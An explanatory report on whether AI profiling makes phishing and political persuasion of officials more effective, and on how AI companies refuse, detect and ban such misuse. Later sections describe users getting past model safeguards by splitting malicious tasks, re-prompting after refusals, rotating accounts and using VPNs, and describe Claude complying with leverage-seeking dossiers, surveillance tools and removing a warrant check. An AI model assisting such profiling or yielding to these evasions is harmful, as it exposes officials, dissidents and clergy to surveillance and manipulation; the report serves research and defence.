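The topic of a phishing email can greatly affect how many recipients click, even when the sender knows nothing personal about them. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany and colleagues tested AI-written emails at a large educational organisation. An email on a timely topic drew clicks from 40 of 227 recipients (18%), while one on a common phishing theme drew a single click from 216. A third kind, written as if from a supervisor to a subordinate, drew clicks from 46 of 241 (19%). Across all three, 35 of the 87 people who clicked then entered data.

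The supervisor's email relied on deference to rank. Impostors can also exploit it in government, where in 2025 people posed as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. These impersonations are weak evidence of profiling, because someone who convincingly imitates a powerful sender may need to know very little about the recipient.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how much each added level of workplace detail helps. They asked 180 working Americans to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project.

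The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% with each level. For example, if 20% of people said they would click at the lowest level, about 34% would say so at the highest. The average rating of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Participants knew that every email was fake and were saying what they would do, so the study is a better guide to which details seem plausible than to how many people would be fooled.

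Recipients also said that details matching their routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious, as did a request that would normally arrive some other way. An email based on a profile of the wrong person could therefore be less convincing than one written without a profile.

### Fear, vanity and deference

All these details make a message relevant by connecting it to the recipient's employer, current work or colleagues. Psychological tailoring means choosing an appeal to fit the recipient's character, such as a warning for someone anxious or praise for someone vain. Nearly every phishing email uses some emotional pressure, but an attacker who uses the same pressure on everyone doesn't need a profile.

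To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to keep the facts in the emails the same and send some recipients an appeal that matched their character and others one that did not. None of the field trials with language models did this. Heiding and colleagues gave their tool standard principles of influence, such as authority and scarcity, and left the question of which principles work on which people for later studies. Francia and colleagues let GPT-4o choose the tone and the kind of pressure, so these could vary at every level of detail.

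In the German trial, eleven people who had clicked on a personalised AI email answered a survey and reported feeling little pressure from the email. This fits the idea that the emails worked by seeming like ordinary business, though eleven answers are too few to prove it.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) came closer to psychological manipulation. The researchers had models write more than 18,000 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Some of the emails exploited emotions that the posts revealed, such as grief, stress or happiness about a promotion. Readers found the AI emails less suspicious than a collection of real phishing emails. But the real emails were also much less personal, so the comparison doesn't show whether the emotional appeal or the relevant details made the difference. The researchers did not send any of the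 AI emails to the people whose posts they used.

Even these emails typically used only one or two facts each from the target's posts, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented most of the other names and places.

Older research gives little reason to think that personality scores would help an attacker much. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes one study in which agreeable, open and extraverted people were more susceptible to phishing, and another in which only conscientiousness was linked to susceptibility. A third study tested 58 people on 50 emails and found correlations between personality traits and susceptibility ranging from −0.11 to 0.18, most of them not statistically significant.

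The findings on anxiety also conflict. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes one study in which people high in neuroticism responded more to emails offering prizes. In another, such people were more distrustful and so more likely to mistake genuine emails for phishing.

A profiler must also infer the trait. Suppose that a trait correlates with susceptibility at 0.18, the highest figure in the 50-email test, and that a model's estimates correlate with the trait at 0.3, as in the studies of social media posts. If the estimates are related to susceptibility only through the trait, their correlation with susceptibility is 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.05, which would make them almost useless for choosing targets.

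Tailoring could still work even if no trait makes people gullible in general. An anxious official might fall for a fake security alert but ignore a fake award, while a vain official might do the opposite. *Interaction of Personality and Persuasion Tactics in Email Phishing Attacks* looked for such a pattern by giving people a personality test and asking them to sort phishing emails from genuine ones. The emails used four principles of persuasion. The study confirmed earlier findings that extraverts are more susceptible, but sorting emails in a study is different from opening them during a working day.

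In *Spear-Phishing Susceptibility Stemming From Personality Traits*, Eftimie, Moinescu and Racuciu (2022) wrote and tested emails designed to exploit several personality traits. A high click rate would not by itself show that tailoring an email to its recipient helped, because the same email might have worked on everyone.

Senior officials may be slightly harder targets than their staff. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* reports that people in leadership positions, who are often less agreeable and more conscientious, are less likely to fall for phishing. An attacker might therefore have more success writing to an assistant with access to the same inbox.

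### Consulting offers to American officials

The people behind one real attempt to approach officials used flattery, but they don't seem to have studied the officials' personalities. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from mainland China, that it called "Silver Lining Playbook". The users drafted emails inviting US state officials, and policy analysts working in business and finance, to give paid advice to clients of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a supposed Hong Kong firm.

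The users asked for urgent subject lines and subtle psychological cues. They also told ChatGPT to cite each recipient's government experience as proof that the person was ideal for the job. In the emails, the users usually promised generous pay for relaxed, confidential work and tried to move the conversation to a video call. Someone using one account also asked for help installing software that can change a person's face during a live call.

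In one case, a user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn page of an American in Shanghai and told ChatGPT to base the email on that person's career. This is the clearest sign of individual research in the operation, and it used information the target had published for employers. Everyone received much the same flattery, supported by different career details. This can work without a personality assessment because many people like to hear that their experience is valuable and would like to be paid for it.

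The users also asked where federal offices were, which states had the most federal officials, and which online forums finance professionals used. They looked up the past interviews and interests of presenters at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. The answers could help with choosing targets, but OpenAI does not connect these questions to particular emails.

OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied and could not tell whether the users had sent the emails. It noted that the tactics resembled those of foreign intelligence services, which several governments say have posed as consulting firms to recruit current and former officials. The case is good evidence that someone wanted to approach officials this way and found a chatbot convenient, but it provides no evidence that the chatbot made the approach more successful.

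### How common this is

Criminals commonly use language models for phishing, but it may be a shrinking share of their activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of that period, while activities that follow a break-in, such as finding accounts on a network, became more common. The most dangerous users were about as likely to use Claude for spear-phishing as the least dangerous.

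The fall does not mean that people received fewer phishing emails, because Anthropic could see only what people did with Claude and included only accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail. Four-fifths of those accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the sample may underrepresent people who just wanted an email written. Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did. The figures also do not show how many of the phishing messages relied on a profile of the recipient.

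Many criminals seem to manage with much cruder targeting. OpenAI describes one scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. Another advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in yachts and fine dining. The scammers behind the dating service assessed victims individually later, when they had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each one in a final payment. OpenAI judged that a scam's success depends strongly on how it reaches people, however much AI the scammers use.

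### Defences

Email filters and staff training both depend on recognising deceptive messages, which becomes harder as the messages become more plausible. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 15%, which would make a filter intolerable in a busy office. Claude caught all of the experts' phishing emails but only 81% of everyday ones.

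A German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. A filter can search for sender names or web addresses that an attacker reuses, and Czybik and colleagues say that sender names could have exposed their own campaign. A few emails sent to a single ministry might not leave such a pattern.

Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found anti-phishing training effective and three that found it had little effect. At their partner university, test emails fooled 5–7% of recipients in 2024, compared with about 4% for a similar generic email in the new trial. Training may have lowered the rate, but more people may also have been on holiday during the new trial. The university had sent staff training materials beforehand and told them to expect test emails, yet the personalised emails still fooled a much larger share of recipients than the generic ones.

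Training also offers less protection when an attacker emails many employees. If 50 employees each have a 10.4% chance of clicking, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is over 99%. Training that halved the click rate would reduce this only to about 93%. Generic emails, with a click rate of 5.9%, would still get at least one click about 95% of the time, so a profile adds little unless the attacker wants a particular person.

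Reporting a phishing email quickly can limit the damage, because one employee can warn the rest. But when Francia and colleagues added more personal detail to the emails, people who would not click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. An organisation could receive fewer warnings about the emails that researchers had found to be the most convincing.

Some technical defences work however good the profile is. A passkey or hardware security key logs a person in with a secret stored on a device, and the device responds only to the genuine website's address. Someone who believes a phishing email therefore has no password to type into the fake site, and the key will not work there. Codes sent by text message are weaker, because a victim can type one into a fake page and the attacker can use it immediately.

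Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring more than a password for important services and limiting what each account can reach, so that one mistake does not expose a whole network. They call such technical controls the most reliable protection, although their trial didn't test them. They also advise removing unnecessary personal details from public pages, but the benefit is limited because public bodies have to publish names and roles. Their results also suggest that people with the most information online are not the easiest to fool.

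A secure login cannot stop an official from sending a document to an impostor or accepting a paid consultancy. The best defence against such requests is to confirm them through a second channel, such as by calling the supposed sender on a number the official already has. This works even if every project detail in the message is correct, because the real sender can say whether they wrote it. A video call arranged by the unverified sender is a poor substitute, because software can change a face.

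Confirming a sender's identity is harder when the sender claims to be a stranger. If an official calls the number on a fake consulting firm's website, the person who answers may be part of the deception. Before agreeing to a call, the official would have to check independently that the firm exists and has real clients, or ask their security office.

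## Whether profiles make persuasion stronger

Changing an official's mind is much harder than getting them to click a link in a phishing email. Language models can clearly write persuasive messages, but it is disputed whether knowing a person's traits lets a model change that person's opinion more than a good general message would.

Testing whether profiles make persuasion stronger requires comparing messages matched to the recipient with a general message. Many experiments instead compare them with messages meant for someone else, which can make a profile look more useful than it is. Suppose a general message moves opinion by 6 points, a matched message also moves it by 6, and a mismatched one by only 3. Matching seems to double the effect, but the sender would have done just as well without a profile.

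### Messages matched to personality

Much of the evidence that profiles make persuasion stronger comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had OpenAI's models write ads for people at opposite ends of a trait, such as one iPhone ad for extraverts and another for introverts. In one study, 471 people compared the ads in each pair and completed a Big Five questionnaire. Preference for the extraverts' ad rose by 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in extraversion. The corresponding figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, but agreeableness made no difference.

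People tend to prefer ads written for people like themselves, and a model can write such ads from a one-line instruction. This preference does not show that a tailored ad would beat a general one. In a stricter test, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. They rated messages written for people like them as more effective, but those messages had no clear effect on how much they would pay or donate.

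Only the last of these studies included general ads. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people who had answered the questionnaire months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad based on their most distinctive trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw a personalised ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a general ad, and said they would spend $117 more. For Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was statistically significant.

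A fuller profile does not automatically lead to a better message. When the researchers first described several traits to ChatGPT at once, it wrote a sentence for each trait instead of combining them, so they settled on one trait per person.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether political ads are more persuasive when they match a single personality trait, openness. Participants in Britain each rated the persuasiveness of ten ads on a five-point scale. For real Facebook ads, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the person and the ad. For ads that ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness, ratings fell by 0.03 points.

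Small effects can add up over a large audience. In a simulation by Simchon and colleagues, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match led an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. But someone can find an ad persuasive without changing their vote, and the researchers did not measure opinions before and after people saw the ads. They also did not compare the rewritten ads with a neutral version.

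### Debates with an informed opponent

Live debates produced a more dramatic result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans and gave each a side to argue on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated in writing for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent was given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

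GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of winning people towards its side than a human without them. This figure combines the benefit of the facts with the benefit of using GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the facts than without them (1.812 divided by 1.219). This comparison measures the effect of personalisation, and the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), with 150 debates for each version. Humans who had the same facts did no better than humans who did not.

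The facts may have helped GPT-4 unusually much in this experiment because Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A debater who can make only a few points gains more from choosing the right ones. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the facts, so the researchers guessed that the facts changed which issues it raised, which fits this explanation.

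### Tests against a strong general message

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether using people's profiles makes messages more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some participants read a message based on accurate information about their demographics and politics, some read one based on false information, and others read a general message.

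Averaged across the issues, the general message moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the accurately targeted message by 4.83 and the falsely targeted one by 3.12. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but there is no sign that targeting helped. GPT-4's messages were also not clearly more persuasive when it had nine facts about a person than when it had one.

On support for NATO, accurate targeting moved opinion by 5.62 points, false targeting by 0.96, and the general message by 8.37. Without the general message for comparison, the experiment would have shown a large benefit from knowing the reader. GPT-4's targeted messages may have relied on stereotypes about groups, which could put off the people they were meant to persuade.

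Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality-matched ads, warned against treating this result as proof that AI cannot make personalised persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, since they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also reported, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a general one.

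### What matters more than personalisation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a far larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it, and some also got nine facts about the participant's demographics and politics. They tried putting this information in the model's instructions, training models on it, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

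On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The table compares this effect with those of other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
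| Having a model trained to predict persuasion choose the replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about 5% of that. Models were about 0.30 points more persuasive for each extra factual claim they made, which means personalisation was worth roughly one or two extra claims. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

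The extra claims were not always true. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

This is strong evidence that knowing someone's demographics and opinions does not make a model much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about personality, because the models received no trait scores.

### Newer experiments

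Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 more than the canvassers did. When the researchers made a model write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same pace, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

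The main results include no test of personalisation. The models were instructed to provide information on political topics, and the amount of information seems to explain most of their lead. The humans who said they had relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values than on facts were no more persuasive than the rest, which hints that tailoring did not help them.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks and then randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished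 with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change was not statistically significant, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic. But more exposure did not seem to help, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings changed their minds no more than others did.

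Both persuasive chatbots argued against the person's own position, which is a basic form of tailoring. Velez and colleagues also asked participants who already used AI to provide a summary of their preferences, so that the new chatbot could adapt to them. Since they did this for all three groups, the experiment cannot show whether the summaries made persuasion more effective. They describe the effects of microtargeting in earlier research as modest.

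### Why the results differ

Researchers still describe the evidence as mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) both cite positive results alongside studies that found little benefit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly personalised its messages. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the experiments compared different things.

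| Experiment | What the model knew | Comparison | Benefit of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads for a weekend in Rome | One personality trait | General ad | 0.43 points on a 7-point rating |
| Ads for sneakers | One personality trait | General ad | Not significant |
| Political ads rewritten by ChatGPT | Whether to aim for high or low openness | Ads that matched less well | 0.03 points on a 5-point rating per standard deviation |
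| Ten-minute debates | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | About 49% higher odds |
| 200-word political messages | Demographic and political facts | General message | None found |
| Conversations on 707 issues | Opinions, reasons and demographic facts | No personal information | 0.43 percentage points |

The clearest evidence that tailoring messages to personality works comes from people's ratings of ads, which are easier to change than opinions or behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity.

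The format may matter too. A profile should help more with a single message than in a long conversation, where people explain what they think and a model can pick up much of what it needs without one. Yet Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit even with single messages, perhaps because demographic facts are weak predictors of which argument will convince a particular reader.

All of these experiments relied on what people reported about themselves. None inferred a recipient's personality from public posts and then tested whether messages based on that inference changed the recipient's opinion.

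### When the profile is wrong

A hostile profiler would usually have to infer an official's traits, and scores inferred from ordinary social media posts correlate at only about 0.3 with self-reports. In one study by Matz and colleagues, people who saw an ad designed for extraverts would pay about $33 more for an iPhone for each extra standard deviation of extraversion. For people whose estimated extraversion is one standard deviation above average, the expected gain is therefore only about $10 (0.3 × $33).

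A message tailored to the wrong profile can also be less persuasive than a general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than general ones in only one study, but appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both.

Suppose a correct match adds 2 points to the effect of a general message, and a wrong match subtracts either 2 or 3. At a correlation of 0.3, a model puts about 60% of people on the correct side of the median. If a wrong match subtracts 2 points, the average gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4 points. The table shows how the gain depends on accuracy.

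| Share of people matched correctly | Average gain if a wrong match costs 2 points | Average gain if it costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 76% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50% (chance) | 0 | −0.5 |

Even if a sender tailored messages only to people with extreme scores and sent everyone else the general version, some of the tailored messages would go to the wrong people. When a model rates someone two standard deviations above average, as it does for only about 2% of people, the chance that they are really above average is about 74%.

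Facts such as a minister's age and party are public and hard to get wrong, so tailoring messages to them avoids most of this problem. However, tailoring to such facts added little persuasive effect in the largest experiments.

### From survey participants to officials

None of these studies reports using legislators or their staff as participants. Most recruited paid volunteers online, while Velez and colleagues recruited ordinary registered voters. Officials differ from both groups, mostly in ways that should make them harder to persuade.

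Many officials have defended their positions in public for years, which may make them harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it, and note that the most politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal facts lost its statistically significant advantage over humans on the topics that provoke the strongest opinions, though the groups were small. Knowledge also offers some protection, as the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

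A senior official is also unlikely to spend 14 minutes typing to an unknown advocate, as the typical participant did in the political conversations with expert humans and AI. The models were more persuasive because they made many claims quickly, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which ones were false. Aides read much of an official's mail, and an aide with an afternoon to check the claims could catch some of the errors. The official will also hear from colleagues and lobbyists they have known for years, whereas the human persuaders in the experiments were strangers.

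Because of party discipline, legislators don't always vote the way they think. Suppose an open conversation changed the minds of 21 legislators in a chamber of 100, the same proportion as among ordinary voters, and one in ten of those 21 then felt free to defy their party. About two votes would change. If personalisation made the conversation 5% more effective, about one more legislator would be persuaded, which would change another tenth of a vote on average.

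The effect of persuasion may also fade before a vote, since a bill can take months to reach one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the expert contests again after five to ten months, the effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Officials may be easier to persuade when they have no firm view and no party line to follow, as may be true of a regulator choosing between two technical standards. An adversary who needs only a few votes can use public statements and voting records to find undecided legislators. Choosing the right people could matter more than adjusting the message to their personalities.

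A profile may also help more with getting an official to reply than with persuading them. In the German phishing trial, details about people's work made them more likely to click. An invitation that mentions an aide's current project could get a reply, and the model could then rely on general arguments.

The most promising way to tailor arguments to officials may be to target their reasons instead of their traits. In the experiments in *When Information Affects Attitudes*, people named the belief most central to their view on an issue. A factual argument against that belief changed their attitudes more, and for longer, than an argument against another relevant belief. Officials often publish their reasons in speeches and explanations of votes, so an adversary could target those reasons without assessing anyone's personality. But the published reason may not be the real one. A legislator who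 cites the cost of a bill may be following the party, in which case a better argument about the cost would not change the legislator's position.

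## What AI companies refuse, detect and miss

Many of the operators used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies forbid hostile profiling and ban people they catch doing it. Their models also refuse some requests, but inconsistently. Claude refused some openly hostile requests but filled in templates on Catholic cardinals that had a section for exploitable leverage.

### What the policies forbid

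Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. It prohibits compiling dossiers on people, or unmasking anonymous ones, to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It also prohibits tracking people's online activity or associations without their consent, rating their trustworthiness without telling them, and building surveillance tools.

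OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban users from evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, whatever their purpose. OpenAI gives profiling and inferring sensitive attributes as examples. Read literally, the rule would stop someone from asking ChatGPT whether a senator is vain. OpenAI also bans political campaigning and lobbying, two common reasons for wanting a profile of an official.

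Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and doesn't mention profiles or dossiers. It prohibits content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, and the use of personal data without legally required consent.

| Company | Main limit on profiling | Relevant exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | Journalism; checks that people have agreed to; tailored contracts for some governments |
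| OpenAI | No classifying people by behaviour or traits | Case-by-case approval, including for intelligence and police work |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring without consent | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work; substantial public benefit |

None of the three policies mentions due diligence on public figures, such as the checks a charity might make before inviting a minister to join its board. Anthropic's rule on dossiers seems to allow this, because the charity does not intend any harm. But its rule on tracking doesn't require harmful intent, so a lobbyist who had Claude watch a senator's public posts every day might break it. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances among the banned uses. An ordinary biography that covers a senator's religion and divorce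 could fit that description.

AI companies can permit governments to do things that other users cannot. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews intelligence and police uses case by case and rules out mass domestic surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* describes a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions.

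### Why the line is hard to draw

A trade association preparing to meet a senator might ask a model for a two-page briefing on how she has voted, what she cares about, whom she trusts and what annoys her. Someone planning to deceive her would want the same briefing. The difference is in how they would use it, which the model cannot observe.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. A reporter could reasonably ask either question. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers. OpenAI also found that requests from the fake consulting firm that wrote to American officials sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment.

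Sometimes the purpose is explicit, though. Anthropic mentions no refusals in its accounts of the dossiers on clergy, European lawmakers and people in Israel, even though the templates for the clergy openly called for leverage. Ambiguity can explain why a model helps with a neutral briefing, but it is a weaker excuse for filling in a template that calls for leverage.

### From refusal to ban

The model is the first safeguard, since it can refuse a request before writing anything. Automated systems then look for signs of misuse, and some can block an answer as the model produces it. Human investigators examine suspicious accounts and try to work out who is behind them. The company bans the accounts and may share indicators (traces such as web addresses and account names) that help others recognise the same operation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team also uses its findings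 to improve these safeguards.

A model answering a single request may not detect misuse that investigators can find by comparing many conversations. OpenAI focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page.

Human review is necessary because hostile profiling is probably rare among chatbot conversations. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and a detector catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations. Out of 10 million conversations, it would flag 90 hostile ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a company that banned every flagged user without review would mostly ban innocent people.

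### What Claude refused

The Iranian case, GTG-34007, involved two units that Anthropic linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. It helped one unit build tools that identified the people behind messaging accounts and matched phone numbers to names. It also helped build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times app, that collected people's identities from social networks.

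The software was probably more useful to the units than the profiles Claude refused to write. A profile covers one person, whereas a working tool can keep identifying people without further help from Claude. Software is also harder to judge, because a program that matches phone numbers to names could be part of an ordinary customer database. That defence is weaker for an extension disguised as a prayer app, although the disguise may not have been obvious from each request.

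Claude refused some requests, but one of the units still used it for profiling. The unit analysed 155,216 tweets with it and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

The Chinese case GTG-14021 concerned "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a police academy student but, after further prompting, wrote the guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another of the three operations that Anthropic grouped under this label, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

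In the same case, a local state security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic considers this scouting of protests the most serious part of the case. Anyone joining the march would have needed the same details, so the request looks dangerous mainly because of who made it.

Another Iranian user was developing spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

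Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection if users can keep trying. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But repeated attempts make the user easier to notice. If automated systems flagged 5% of attempts, the chance of flagging at least one of the ten would be about 40%. A company that investigates repeated refusals can therefore catch people whom refusals alone would not stop.

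### Partial refusals

Some refusals remove the worst part of an operation without ending it. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused and that the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have prevented an arrest.

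Claude also declined several requests from the contractor who was recruiting informants in Syria, including requests for help with covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. It still drafted and translated the messages offering money.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes similar results with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When a different group of users asked for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media, it gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. The advice was probably of little value, since any database manual contains similar information.

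### What detection misses

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection or investigations. It learned of the other two from tips, one from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. Similarly, OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta.

These numbers don't measure what share of operations the companies catch, because nobody knows how many they miss. Companies can also detect an operation late. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates had used Claude in hundreds of sessions, and the files on European lawmakers already existed when Anthropic banned the account.

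Someone who loses an account can open another. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Iranian users got around a block on their country with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. The people OpenAI reported to Anthropic had returned to ChatGPT after earlier misuse.

Shared indicators are more useful against fake accounts than against private dossiers. A social network can remove a fake account once it has the account's name, but a file on a bishop may never appear online. For the operation against clergy, Anthropic's indicators covered the types of target, the report templates and the security services' vocabulary. Another AI company could search for these, but a bishop who had been profiled could do little with them. In describing the files on lawmakers and clergy, Anthropic does not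 mention warning the people profiled.

### When operators use other models

A ban can do little once a system is finished. A consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a Malian phone surveillance platform. Anthropic stopped the consultant's work with Claude, but this did not stop the surveillance because the platform runs on local models.

Claude had also missed a clear warning sign when the consultant asked to remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. A request to bypass a legal check is much easier to recognise as suspicious than a request for a database.

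Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that the company had seen operators move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans made its own models too hard to use. The Chinese police campaign against Sanae Takaichi likewise went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. OpenAI found that the user who made the request had mentioned the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers.

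Open-weight models are good enough for much of this work. DeepSeek-V3 did best in the test on German politicians' displayed traits, and small open-weight models wrote the profiles for phishing emails to thousands of German university employees. A developer can train such a model to refuse but cannot see what people do with a private copy or ban them from using it.

Still, some operators with access to Chinese models continue to use American ones. The police user asked ChatGPT to polish reports, and other Chinese operators used it to write posts criticising American AI. OpenAI could not determine why they preferred ChatGPT. They may have found it better or just been used to it.

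### What bans still achieve

A ban works best when an operator is still building its system. S2T was still running a pilot when Anthropic cut off its access. It may have continued with another model, but it would have had to adapt its system and test the results again. The Malian consultant would also need another model, or human programmers, to repair and extend Lakana 360.

Investigations also produce public evidence. Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude their locations, employers and jobs, which Anthropic used to help identify the institutions behind the operations. Without OpenAI's investigation of the Chinese police user, outsiders would know much less about the teams that harass dissidents.

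AI companies lose this evidence when operators move to private models. Stricter safeguards could therefore stop less capable users while pushing well-funded agencies to models the companies can't monitor. That is a real drawback, but it would be hard to justify writing dossiers for a security service just to keep watching it.

### How often models comply

Threat reports describe selected cases, so they cannot show how often models comply with requests to profile officials. A fair test would give many models, including open-weight ones, the same requests with an innocent purpose, a hostile purpose and no stated purpose, and repeat each request several times. No results from such a test seem to have been published.

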